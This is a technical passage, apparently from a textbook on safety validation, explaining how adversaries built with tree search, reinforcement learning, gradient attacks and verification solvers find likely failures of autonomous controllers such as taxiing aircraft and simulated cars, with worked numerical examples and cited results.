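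In the three-step lane example, a first displacement of 0.99 has a log-probability of −0.490 (again without the constant) and leaves the car at 0.99 with two steps to go. The most likely way to reach 3 from there scores −1.335. The correct Q is the sum, −1.825, which is the score of the most likely failure. With only one step left, reaching 3 from the same offset would require a displacement of 2.11, which would score −2.22. The network therefore needs both the time left and the car's position as inputs.

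Adjusting the network for one state also changes its estimates for similar states, so experience from one starting position helps with others. The usual DQN outputs one value for each disturbance on a fixed list, so it cannot choose from a continuous range.

Policy-gradient methods don't have this restriction. The network outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the adversary draws its disturbance from that distribution. After a batch of runs, training raises the probability of disturbances that led to higher returns than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to lower returns. Two common variants, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limit how much one update can change the policy, because a large update based on a noisy batch can ruin it.

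Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) trained such an adversary with TRPO on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*. The adversary controlled the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors, and a rule-based driver model controlled the car. The adversary's network was recurrent, so it carried a memory from one step to the next, and its inputs were its own previous disturbance and the starting state. If the simulator is deterministic given the disturbances, the starting state and the history of disturbances can stand in for the current state, as the list of seeds does in MCTS.

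Five quantities can vary at the start: the pedestrian's position in two directions, the car's position and both speeds. Splitting each range in two gives 32 regions, and splitting it in three gives 243, so a separate search for each region soon becomes impractical. At the midpoints of the 32 regions, MCTS found 21 collisions, recurrent adversaries trained separately for each midpoint found 30, and a single adversary trained on random starts found 25. The single adversary's collisions were more likely on average than those from the specialised searches, and its lowest total penalty was 98.9, against their 125.5. When it could also try other starts within each region, it found a collision in all 32, but the other solvers did not have this option.

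The single adversary needed about 100 updates to converge. According to the paper, each update used 1,000 runs of at most 50 steps, but the stated batch size of 500,000 steps equals 10,000 runs of that length, so training took between 100,000 and a million runs. If MCTS needed 2,000 runs per start, as in the aircraft tests, the learned adversary would save runs only for a tester with more than 50 starts to examine, and possibly more than 500. Koren and Kochenderfer also used a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 1, so a disturbance at the fiftieth step counted 61 per cent as much as one at the first.

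### Which solver to use

| | MCTS | Deep Q-learning | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances | a short list, or random seeds | a fixed list | continuous, several values at once |
| Starting states | one per search | many | many |
| Simulator use | thousands of runs per start | heavy training, then cheap to reuse | heavy training, then cheap to reuse |
| Reproducing a failure | replay the stored seeds or disturbances | replay the stored disturbances | replay the stored disturbances; the policy itself draws at random |
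| Main way to get stuck | too few runs to explore later steps | wrong value estimates | the spread shrinks around the first failure found |

Monte Carlo tree search took 1 to 6 hours to search for failures in Julian and colleagues' taxiing controller from one starting state, while deep Q-learning took 24 to 36 hours to cover many starting states. Neither tree search nor deep reinforcement learning handles thousands of raw pixels well.

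No learning algorithm is best for every problem. *Dynasto* (2026), which trains one simulated car to cause collisions with another, compared DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (another method for continuous actions) and found that DQN consistently gave the strongest results. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, by Guo, Brittain and Wei, instead uses PPO to train an adversary that steers several aircraft at once. The controllers under test are neural networks that advise other aircraft on their speed. All the hostile aircraft share one network, and each training run assigns the hostile and tested roles at random, so the adversary cannot learn, for example, that the leading aircraft is always the one under test. The reward depends only on the distance between aircraft, not on probability, so the search looks for any failure rather than the most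 likely one.

All these solvers can settle on a local optimum, a sequence that no small change improves although a very different one would score higher. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* warns of this, and the taxiing results include a clear example. MCTS found a failure with a log-likelihood of −147.9 when it had two disturbances to choose from, but its best was −249.5 when it had six, including the same two. Adding choices can't make the true optimum worse, so the larger search missed a better failure. Repeating a search with different random seeds can expose such misses, but agreement between the repeats doesn't prove that they found the optimum.

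### Starting from a failure in a cheap simulator

Realistic simulators can be so slow that even thousands of runs are too many. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first look for a failure in a fast, simplified simulator, then use the backward algorithm to adapt it to the realistic one. Tim Salimans and Richard Chen devised this algorithm in 2018 to learn a difficult video game from a single demonstration. Here, the failure from the simplified simulator serves as the demonstration.

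Training in the slow simulator starts ten steps before the end of that failure, so the adversary has only a few disturbances left to choose. Whenever a batch of runs produces a failure, the starting point moves four steps back, until the adversary can cause a failure from the beginning. To see why this helps, suppose that a failure needs ten particular disturbances in a row and that a random choice has a one in ten chance of being right at each step. Finding the whole sequence by chance takes about ten billion tries, while learning it backwards one step at a time takes about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all.

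The adversary still varies its disturbances during training, so it can deviate from the demonstration if the high-fidelity simulator behaves differently. If it finds no failure within a set number of updates, the starting point moves back anyway. After five such moves in a row, the program rejects the demonstration as an artefact of the low-fidelity simulator. It rejects many such artefacts early, while the runs are still short.

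Koren and colleagues tested this on the pedestrian crossing, again with a rule-based driver model. The table shows how many simulator steps it took to find a failure.

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Expensive steps, backward algorithm | Expensive steps, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
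| Filter that tracks the pedestrian switched off | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| Simple sensor noise instead of simulated lidar | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The method saves computing time only if the fast simulator is sufficiently faster than the slow one. In the tracking-filter case, a step in the fast simulator has to take less than about a quarter as long as a step in the slow one. Each figure comes from a single search, so chance may account for part of the differences. On DriveSim, an industrial simulator made by NVIDIA, the algorithm found a failure after 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four and a half days.

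Starting with the network already trained in the low-fidelity simulator, rather than a new one, further reduced the number of high-fidelity steps, to 2,840 in the rounding case and 2,750 in the tracking-filter case. In other trials, however, the trained network found no failure where a new network did. Koren and colleagues suspect that the trained network had already narrowed its range of disturbances too far to explore. They recommend trying the trained network first and a new one if that fails.

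When a failure exists only in the computationally intensive simulator, this search has no counterpart to start from and is less likely to find it. That matters little to a tester who wants one instructive failure, but it would distort an estimate of how often the controller fails. Searches that start from known failures can also return those same failures. *DreamTest* (2026), which uses a learned model of the environment to predict which starting conditions will make a controller fail, raises this problem for test searches in general. It counts only new failures, and it re-runs every case on the final controller because some recorded failures date from earlier in training.

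### Guidance from states that people mark as dangerous

Sometimes the tester has no probability model for the disturbances. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) used MCTS to test a neural controller on a simulated motorway, where the adversary gave each of the eight nearest cars one of five commands. That makes 390,625 combinations per step, and the cars' choices depend on one another. They asked people to label recorded situations as dangerous or safe, trained a network on the labels and used its output to reward the adversary at each step. When the network is unsure, the reward relies more on the distance to the car ahead.

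They also tried a version without human labels, which treats a state as critical if the controller's best action has a much higher estimated value than its average action. This measure can mislead. When a car is boxed in on both sides but following at a safe distance, it has only one good action, so the state is classed as critical. Just before an unavoidable crash, all actions are equally bad, so the state is not classed as critical.

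Du and Driggs-Campbell judged the failures by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe driving. In one of two starting situations, adding human guidance to the distance reward raised the median share of unsafe states in a failure run from 21 to 32 per cent. The version based on the controller's own values made little difference. Human guidance therefore led to runs with more dangerous driving, but these figures don't show that it found failures with less simulation. Because the reward contains no probabilities, the failures may also be very unlikely.

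### Connecting the search to a simulator

After choosing a solver, a tester still has to connect it to the simulator and the controller. Gimitest, an open-source tool by Gross and colleagues, does this for simulators that follow the common Gymnasium interface, which has a `reset` function to start a run and a `step` function to advance it. Gimitest wraps both functions in a class that the tester can modify, so that an adversary can perturb the observations through `step` and the tester can set the starting conditions through `reset`. Most simulators don't otherwise let the user choose those conditions. The tool also logs every run and works with several controllers at once.

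The tester supplies the search method and, for adaptive stress testing, the disturbance model and the miss distance. Gymnasium distinguishes runs that end because of an event from runs that reach a time limit, but the older OpenAI Gym reports both with a single flag. An adversary that relies on that flag alone could receive the failure bonus for a run that timed out.

The search finds failure sequences for one controller, and a retrained controller may respond to them differently. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by running candidate tests on a set of different controllers and keeping varied tests that are difficult but solvable. These tests can serve as a quick first check on a new version of the controller before a fresh search.

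### When the search finds no failure

If a search finds no failure, this shows only that one solver, with a certain number of runs, found none from the chosen starting states with the disturbances it was allowed. It doesn't give an upper limit on the probability of failure, but plain random simulation does. If 2,000 independent random runs contain no failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one run in 670 fails. This calculation requires runs drawn from the disturbance model, and an adaptive search deliberately draws them differently, so a tester who needs such a limit has to run random simulations as well.

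A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence that the controller is robust if the same search has been shown to find failures when they exist. To test this, the tester can raise the perturbation bound or build a known fault into the controller, then check that the search finds a failure in the same number of runs. If it misses the known fault, the earlier empty result is only weak evidence of robustness.

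The method can also compare two systems, because it can search both equally thoroughly for failures. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, then another 2,700 for the reverse. They found cases where only ACAS X failed in 10 encounters, and cases where only TCAS failed in 22. ACAS X had also been the safer system in large random simulations.

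## Choosing the worst perturbation at one step with gradients or a verification solver

An adversary that sets every pixel of an image has far too many perturbations to choose from, and their number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Even if each pixel could only go up or down by δ, doubling the width and height of the taxiing controller's small image would raise the number of possible perturbations at each step from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁵¹².

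The remedy is to have the adversary choose only how large the perturbation may be and which way it should push the command, for example "at most 0.035 per pixel, steer left". A separate program, the inner optimiser, then searches for the pixel changes that push the command furthest in that direction. This search needs no simulation, because the command depends only on the network and the image. The inner optimiser needs access to the network, but the simulator can remain a black box.

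### One number instead of 128

Julian and colleagues represented the size and direction of each disturbance with one signed number. A value of +0.035 means the largest increase in the rudder command that pixel changes of up to 0.035 can cause, and −0.035 means the largest decrease. At each step, their adversary chose from two to six such values.

In principle, this shortcut does not exclude the best perturbation if the controller has no memory and issues a single command, because the perturbation then affects the aircraft only through that command. At the smallest bound that allows a given command, that command is the most extreme one available. If the adversary picks that bound, the inner optimiser therefore returns the smallest perturbation that produces the command. In practice, the adversary has only a few bounds to choose from and may be unable to produce a command that needs a bound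 between two of them.

The argument also depends on the disturbance model. Julian and colleagues computed the likelihood of a perturbation from its largest pixel change alone. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the log-probability penalty for a change of 0.035 is 6.1 (without the constant), whether it affects one pixel or all 128. If pixel errors were independent, the penalty for changing all 128 pixels by 0.035 would be 784, and the adversary would do better to change only the pixels with the most influence.

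### The fast gradient sign method

The gradient of the command, g, has one entry for each input value, which says how fast the command changes as that input changes. If the inputs change by small amounts η₁ to ηₙ, the command changes by approximately

g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Each η lies between −δ and δ, so no term can exceed δ × |g|, the bound times the absolute value of that gradient entry. A term reaches this maximum when η = δ × sign(g), the same rule as for the weights of a linear function. The terms don't affect one another, so the largest total shift is

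δ × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Reversing every sign gives the largest shift the other way. This use of the gradient's signs is called the fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced for image classifiers. The paper used the gradient of a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. Computing that gradient takes one backward pass through the network, as in training. In one test the method made a network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

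If a linear controller gave 128 pixels equal weight, the best of 5,000 patterns that randomly raise or lower each pixel would typically shift its output only about a third as far as the worst perturbation would. In the taxiing tests, a search that used the best of 5,000 random perturbations at each step found no failure.

The formula is exact only while the network behaves linearly. Take a controller with three inputs whose steering command changes by

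0.5η₁ − 0.2η₂ + 0.1η₃ − 0.4 × max(0, η₁ + η₃ − 0.05)

The last term contains a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common neural network component that outputs zero unless its input is positive. Without a perturbation the ReLU is off, so the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). For δ = 0.1, the method changes the inputs by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1 and predicts a shift of 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.08. But these changes turn the ReLU on, which reduces the actual shift by 0.06, to 0.02. With δ = 0.02 the ReLU would stay off, and the predicted shift of 0.016 would be exact.

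Real networks contain many such bends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in networks made of linear pieces, an image and its altered version usually lie on different pieces, and the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. The method's success therefore doesn't show that networks are linear over the distance it moves the input.

### Projected gradient descent

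Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. With a step size α, it repeats

x ← clip(x + α × sign(g(x)))

where "clip" moves any input that has strayed more than δ from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. Despite the name, the method climbs here, because the adversary wants the largest shift. In the three-input example with α = 0.04, it proceeds as follows.

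| Step | Changes to the three inputs | Shift in the command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04, −0.04, 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.08, −0.08, 0 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.1, −0.1, −0.04 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.1, −0.1, −0.08 | 0.062 |

The first step turns the ReLU on, which reverses the sign of the third gradient entry, so the method starts lowering the third input instead of raising it. From step 3 on, the third input alternates between −0.04 and −0.08. The true maximum is 0.065, with the third input at −0.05, and a smaller step size would come closer to it.

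Iterative attacks are not always stronger than single-step ones. In *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning*, ul Abdeen and Jin (2025) report that the single-step method reduced the reward of three simulated walking robots more than PGD and another iterative method did. They attribute this partly to resampling and repeated clipping. An iterative attack can also stop short of the bound, since ten steps of δ/20 cover only half the distance. A simple safeguard is to compute the single-step perturbation as well and keep whichever shifts the command more. The choice of loss also affects how much harm an attack does. Ul Abdeen and Jin's attacks lowered the probability of the controller's chosen action, which does not necessarily lead to a more harmful action.

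### Asking a solver for the largest shift

Gradient methods return a perturbation but don't show whether another would have a larger effect. A verification solver can determine this for a small enough network. Given an image, a bound δ and a threshold ε, it either returns a perturbation within δ that raises the command by at least ε or proves that none exists.

To turn these yes-or-no results into a maximum, Julian and colleagues narrow an interval that contains it. The lower end starts at zero and the upper end at a value that the shift cannot reach. If the tester doesn't know such a value, the program raises the upper end until the solver proves that the shift is impossible. Each round then goes as follows:

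1. Place N thresholds at equal distances inside the interval and run all N queries in parallel.
2. Move the lower end up to the highest threshold for which the solver found a perturbation, and store that perturbation.
3. Move the upper end down to the lowest threshold that the solver proved impossible.
4. Stop when the interval is narrower than the tolerance.

Ten thresholds divide the interval into eleven parts, so each round shrinks it by a factor of 11. An interval of length 1 shrinks to 0.091, then 0.0083, then 0.00075, so three rounds are enough for the tolerance of 0.003 that Julian and colleagues used. This tolerance is the rudder command that their controller issues when it estimates that the aircraft is 20 cm off the centre line. Halving the interval with one query at a time takes nine queries, because eight leave it at 0.0039.

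The parallel search runs 30 queries instead of nine, so it saves time only if enough processors are free. At best it takes a third as long, but each round lasts until its slowest query finishes. Julian and colleagues ran their ten queries on a six-core computer, so they probably saved less time than that.

ReLUs make the problem hard for the solver. Once the solver fixes which ones are on and which are off, the network is linear and the largest shift is easy to compute. The three-input controller has one ReLU, so the solver has two cases to check, and both give a maximum of 0.065. A network with 32 ReLUs has up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Solvers can exclude most of them without checking each one, but the number to check in the worst case still doubles with each added ReLU.

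Julian and colleagues therefore designed their network to suit the solver. They shrank the camera image to 128 grey values and used only 32 ReLUs. The network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, which a linear formula converts into a rudder command. They merged this formula into the network's last layer so that the solver could maximise the rudder command directly. A tester who receives a finished controller with millions of weights can't make such changes and usually has to rely on gradients.

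### The largest error now may do less harm later

An inner optimiser that always pushes the command as far as possible in the same direction may miss a failure. With δ = 0.035, pushing the taxiing aircraft to the left at every step did not take it off the taxiway, but the search found a failure that began with a push to the right.

Choosing the action that looks worst at each step can also go wrong. Suppose a car reaches a fork and takes a mountain road or a motorway with equal probability. The motorway gives a return of 6. The mountain road gives 10 if the car takes a sharp bend correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The undisturbed controller gets the bend right nine times out of ten, so the mountain road gives an average return of 9. A perturbation can change the probabilities by up to 0.3 at the fork and 0.5 at the bend.

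| Adversary | Chance of taking the mountain road | Chance of taking the bend correctly | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Pushes towards the action that looks worse | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| Plans ahead | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

The planning adversary pushes the car towards the better road because it can cause more damage there. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) use small examples like this in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* to prove that four common one-step rules can miss the worst adversary. The rules are to make the best action less likely, to make the worst action more likely, to lower the estimated value of the controller's action, and to change the action probabilities as much as possible.

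The rule that lowers the estimated value can have the same problem, even though a value estimate includes future rewards. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an attack of this type. Some training algorithms produce a critic, a second network that estimates the return of an action, and the attack follows the gradient of the critic's estimate back to the observation. According to the paper, the resulting perturbations should have a long-term effect. But a critic trained without an adversary estimates the return as if no disturbance will follow. At the fork, this critic would estimate a return of 9 for the mountain road and 6 for the motorway, so the attack would push the car onto the motorway.

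### A director that chooses the direction

Sun and colleagues combine planning with gradients. A reinforcement learning agent, the director, observes the true state and chooses how the controller's action should change. A fixed optimisation procedure, the actor, then uses gradients to find an observation within δ that causes this change. The director's reward is the negative of the controller's, so it learns which changes do the most damage over a whole run.

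The director's output depends on the type of controller:

- If the controller chooses its action at random from a list, the director outputs a direction in which to shift the probabilities. The entries sum to zero, because raising one probability lowers others. The actor pushes the probabilities as far as it can in that direction.
- If the controller always takes its highest-scoring action, the director names a target action. The actor maximises the gap between that action's score and the next best.
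- If the commands are continuous, such as motor torques, the director names a target command and the actor brings the controller's output as close to it as δ allows. The director can therefore also ask for a moderate change when an extreme one would do less harm.

For controllers that choose actions at random from a list, Sun and colleagues proved that at least one worst adversary always pushes the action probabilities as far as δ allows. The director therefore only has to choose the direction of the push, and an optimal director with an exact actor forms a worst possible adversary. In an Atari game, the director's choice then involves at most 18 actions instead of 28,224 pixel changes.

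Sun and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with δ between 0.05 and 0.15. The table gives the attacked controller's average reward. The "Direct" column is for the adversary Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, which learns to set every observation value itself.

| Robot | Observed values | No attack | Random | Largest change at each step | Direct | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
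| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |

The advantage over the direct adversary was greatest on Ant, which has by far the most observation values, but on HalfCheetah the direct adversary did more damage. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the experiments used a director with limited training and an actor that took a single gradient step. The results for the director and actor come from the strongest of 50 trained adversaries, so a tester who trains only one should expect a weaker attack.

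The direct adversary was harder to train than the director and actor. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings on Walker. With the direct adversary, only one combination lowered the reward to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the undisturbed level. With the director and actor, about a fifth lowered it below 2,000, but a tester who tried only one or two combinations could still easily have concluded that the controller was robust.

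The director and actor can outperform the direct adversary even when the observation is small. In MountainCar, which has only two observation values, the direct adversary reduced the reward to −128, while the director and actor reduced it to −199.45, close to the minimum of −200. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the actor, which excludes weak perturbations and so makes exploration easier.

In the Atari game Pong, the director and actor reduced the score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, with δ = 0.0002, only about a twentieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The direct adversary, trained for the same number of steps, reduced it only to 20. At a more realistic bound of three brightness levels, the director and actor reduced the RoadRunner score of a network trained to resist perturbations from about 39,100 to 1,366, while the next strongest attack reduced it to 9,808. Another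 network was trained so that over 98 per cent of its actions in the game BankHeist could be proved immune to perturbations of one brightness level. None of the attacks noticeably reduced its score at that bound.

The director needs an actor with access to the controller's gradients. Zhang and colleagues' direct adversary doesn't need gradients, so it remains the better choice for a controller supplied without its weights, especially one with few observation values.

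### When gradients hide a weakness

If a gradient attack finds only small shifts, the controller may be steady or the gradient may be misleading. Gradient masking occurs when a misleading gradient makes a network look more robust than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences for image classifiers at a major conference relied on this effect, and showed how to get around it. The same problem affects the adversary's search, because more simulation will not make up for weak perturbations from the inner optimiser.

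*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can spoil gradients. The defence can include a calculation without a useful derivative, add randomness, or chain so many calculations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Ordinary controllers can have the same features even when nobody added them as a defence. For example, a controller may round pixel values to whole numbers, and rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

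Limited numerical precision can also make a computed gradient zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this in networks trained on voting data, whose outputs were so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly those values. Controllers can have the same problem if they limit their command with a function such as tanh, which levels off near −1 and 1. For an input of 10, 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh to exactly 1, and the computed gradient is zero. The gradient sign method then leaves the observation unchanged. The tester can avoid this by using the gradient of the value before tanh.

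A poorly chosen objective can have the same effect. For example, the squared distance between the new command and the original one has a gradient of zero at the unperturbed observation, where the distance is smallest, so the attack has to start from a randomly perturbed observation.

The sign method ignores the gradient's length, so a small gradient does no harm by itself unless it is zero. An unstable direction is a more serious problem. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with conventionally trained ones. Under PGD, accuracy on a standard set of small images was 5 per cent with conventional training and 56 per cent with reinforcement learning. Successive gradients in the conventional network had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same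 direction. In the network trained by reinforcement learning, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the one before.

Most of the apparent robustness disappeared under other attacks, which showed that harmful perturbations still existed but PGD often failed to find them. A stronger gradient attack reduced the accuracy of the two networks to 16.7 and 15.4 per cent, and a random search without gradients reduced it to 12.0 and 11.6 per cent. Images altered to fool the conventional network reduced the other network's accuracy to 8.3 per cent.

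Zou and colleagues' networks were classifiers, and reinforcement learning doesn't always make gradients unreliable. Sun and colleagues used PGD to push a Pong-playing network towards randomly chosen actions and succeeded every time, while the same attack on an image classifier of similar design succeeded in only 15 per cent of cases. The Pong network was trained by deep Q-learning, whereas Zou and colleagues used a policy-gradient method, so a tester has to check each controller individually.

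One check is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for an image-compression defence that had withstood 400 steps of PGD. The attack did about as well with noise, which suggested the gradient had contained little useful information. Another check is to raise δ until the adversary can replace almost the whole image. If the attack still can't change the command, it is probably faulty. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), it is a strong warning sign if an attack without access to the network succeeds where one with full access fails.

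Passing such checks doesn't prove that the gradients are reliable. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a widely used list of five warning signs does not cover every case of gradient masking. If the network is small enough, a tester can run the solver on a sample of the images from the search and compare the solver's largest shifts with those the gradient method found. In the three-input example, this comparison would show that PGD reached 95 per cent of the true maximum and the single-step method only 31 per cent.

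## Using gradients across the whole sequence

A gradient attack on a single image shows how each pixel changes the next command, but not whether that command brings a failure closer. If both the controller and the simulator are differentiable, a program can trace each disturbance's effect through the rest of the run. With one simulated run and one backward calculation, it can compute how much each disturbance reduces the failure margin, which is how far the run is from failure. The tester can use this to improve the whole sequence of disturbances at once, whereas reinforcement learning must find the disturbances that matter by trial and error.

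### The chain rule through controller and simulator

Let x be the state, w the error added to the observation, π the controller and f the simulator, and suppose for simplicity that each value is a single number:

u(t) = π(x(t) + w(t))

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Write π′ for the change in the command per unit of change in the observation, and f_x and f_u for the change in the next state per unit of change in the current state and in the command. The number in brackets is the step. An error at the second step can affect x(2) only through the second command:

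dx(2)/dw(1) = f_u(1) × π′(1)

An error at the first step changes x(1), which affects x(2) in two ways. The second step starts from a different place, and the controller also observes that different place:

dx(2)/dw(0) = [f_x(1) + f_u(1) × π′(1)] × f_u(0) × π′(0)

For the lane-keeping controller that corrects a tenth of the offset it reads, f_x and f_u are 1 and π′ is −0.1. A unit error at the second step therefore moves the car by −0.1. A unit error at the first step moves it by −0.09, because the controller corrects a tenth of that error's effect at the second step.

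Each further step adds another factor like the one in square brackets. A program starts with the effect of the final state on the failure margin, then works backward through the run, multiplying by these factors and computing the gradient for each disturbance as it goes. For 50 images of 128 pixels each, one backward pass gives all 6,400 entries of the gradient. Changing one pixel at a time and rerunning the simulation would take 6,400 extra runs.

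Automatic differentiation software does this without anyone writing out the derivatives, but it must keep the intermediate results of the whole run in memory. In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) measured how much longer a simulated run takes when it also computes gradients. A camera-guided car crossing an intersection took 6.65 seconds instead of 2.22, and a camera-guided drone took 1.77 seconds instead of 0.39. Across all their tasks, runs with gradients took 1.1 to 4.7 times as long.

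### Where the gradient is missing or misleading

Contact between solid objects makes the outcome change abruptly. A wheel that clips a kerb ends up in a different place from one that narrowly misses it, but the kerb has no effect on the gradient for the near miss. Cameras cause a similar problem when one object moves in front of another and pixels switch from one to the other. Dawson and colleagues reduced these abrupt changes by blurring the scene and rounding off its shapes.

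When a controller makes a discrete choice, such as whether to brake or coast, a very small change in the observation usually doesn't alter the choice, so the gradient is zero even if a slightly larger change would reverse it. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, had this problem with a lunar lander whose controller was a table of actions. They trained a neural network to imitate the table and searched for failures of the network instead. A tester who does this should replay each failure on the original controller, because the network may have flaws of its own.

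A compiled program such as ACAS X provides no derivatives, and neither do most realistic simulators. Dawson and colleagues could not use CARLA, a common driving simulator, so they wrote their own simulator and renderer. Simpler simulators can be misleading. One of their controllers failed in 4.4 per cent of simulated trials but in 5 of 20 trials on a one-tenth-scale model car.

Even where every derivative exists, multiplying many of them can give very small or very large values. If each step multiplies the effect of an earlier error by 0.9, about 0.5 per cent of it remains after 50 steps. The small gradient is correct because the controller has removed most of the error. If each step multiplies the effect by 1.2, it grows about 9,100 times over the same 50 steps. That gradient is also correct, but only for very small changes, because a larger change soon takes the system to states where the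 linear approximation no longer holds.

The margin may not be smooth either. If it is the smallest distance between two vehicles during a run, its gradient depends only on the moment of closest approach, even if another moment was almost as dangerous.

### The most likely failure when the system is linear

For a linear system with normally distributed disturbances, the gradient gives the most likely failure directly. Put all the disturbances of a run into one list w, with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ contains their variances, and the other entries describe how they vary together. Let b be the margin of the undisturbed run and g the amount by which each disturbance reduces the margin per unit. The run fails when

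g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … + gₙwₙ ≥ b, or gᵀw ≥ b for short.

The logarithm of the normal density is −½ wᵀΣ⁻¹w plus a constant, so the most likely failure has the smallest wᵀΣ⁻¹w of all the sequences with gᵀw = b. By the same argument as in the three-step example, Σ⁻¹w must be proportional to g at that minimum. Therefore w = λΣg for some number λ, and inserting this in gᵀw = b gives λ = b/(gᵀΣg). The result is

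w* = bΣg / (gᵀΣg)

In the three-step lane example, g is (0.81, 0.9, 1), b is 3 and Σ is the identity matrix. The formula gives displacements of 0.99, 1.09 and 1.22, which match the most likely failure found earlier.

The distance of w* from the undisturbed run, measured in standard deviations, is

β = b / √(gᵀΣg)

The sum gᵀw is normally distributed with variance gᵀΣg, so it reaches b with probability Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, β is 1.91, which gives the 2.8 per cent stated earlier. A single sequence is enough to determine the total probability here because the failures lie on one side of a flat boundary.

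The formula also covers errors that persist, because Σ can include correlations between displacements. If neighbouring displacements in the example have a correlation of 0.5 and the first and last have a correlation of 0.25, the most likely failure has displacements of 1.01, 1.20 and 1.10. β falls to 1.41 and the probability of failure rises to 7.9 per cent, even though no single displacement is larger on average.

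A tester who has a bound on the perturbations instead of a disturbance model can use the same gradient. To cause a failure with the smallest peak disturbance, the tester moves every disturbance by b/(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry. In the example, this gives the 1.107 found earlier. This is the fast gradient sign method applied to the whole run.

### Repeating the calculation for nonlinear systems

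With a neural controller the gradient changes along the way, so the program has to repeat the calculation. Structural engineers, who use the method to estimate how likely a load is to exceed a structure's strength, call it the first-order reliability method. Starting from the undisturbed run, each round goes as follows:

1. Simulate the run with the current disturbances w, and record the margin m (negative if the run goes past the point of failure) and the gradient g.
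2. Set b = m + gᵀw, the margin that a linear system with this gradient would have without disturbances.
3. Replace w by bΣg/(gᵀΣg).
4. Stop when w no longer changes and the margin is zero.

As an example, take a controller that can correct only a limited amount per step:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5 × tanh(x(t)) + w(t)

Near the middle of the lane, the controller removes half of the offset, but it never moves the car back by more than 0.5. The disturbances and the failure threshold of 3 stay the same.

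| Round | Displacements | Simulated x(3) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57, 1.14, 2.29 | 3.29 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 0.89, 1.41, 1.57 | 3.03 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 1.05, 1.39, 1.44 | 3.00 | 2.26 |
| Final | 1.13, 1.36, 1.40 | 3.00 | 2.26 |

The first round assumes that the controller always removes half of the offset, so it puts most of the displacement at the end of the sequence. Later rounds account for the limit and shift some of the displacement to earlier steps. The estimated probability of failure rises from 0.44 per cent after the first round to 1.2 per cent after the last. Numerical integration gives about 1.5 per cent. The formula's estimate is lower because it treats the curved boundary between safe and failing sequences as flat.

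The iteration can overshoot and start to alternate between two sequences. Shorter steps usually help. Disturbances that don't follow a normal distribution must be transformed into ones that do. More seriously, the sequence the iteration finds is the most likely in its neighbourhood but may not be the most likely overall.

### Gradient search against simulated annealing

*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) uses gradients through the closed loop without access to the equations of the controller or the plant. The method is "gray-box" because it needs only linear approximations of the whole system at points along a run, which the modelling program Simulink can produce automatically. It interpolates between these approximations, passes the gradient backwards from the moment at which the run came closest to violating the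 requirement, and adjusts the input at every moment. If the new run is better, the next step is larger. Otherwise, it is smaller.

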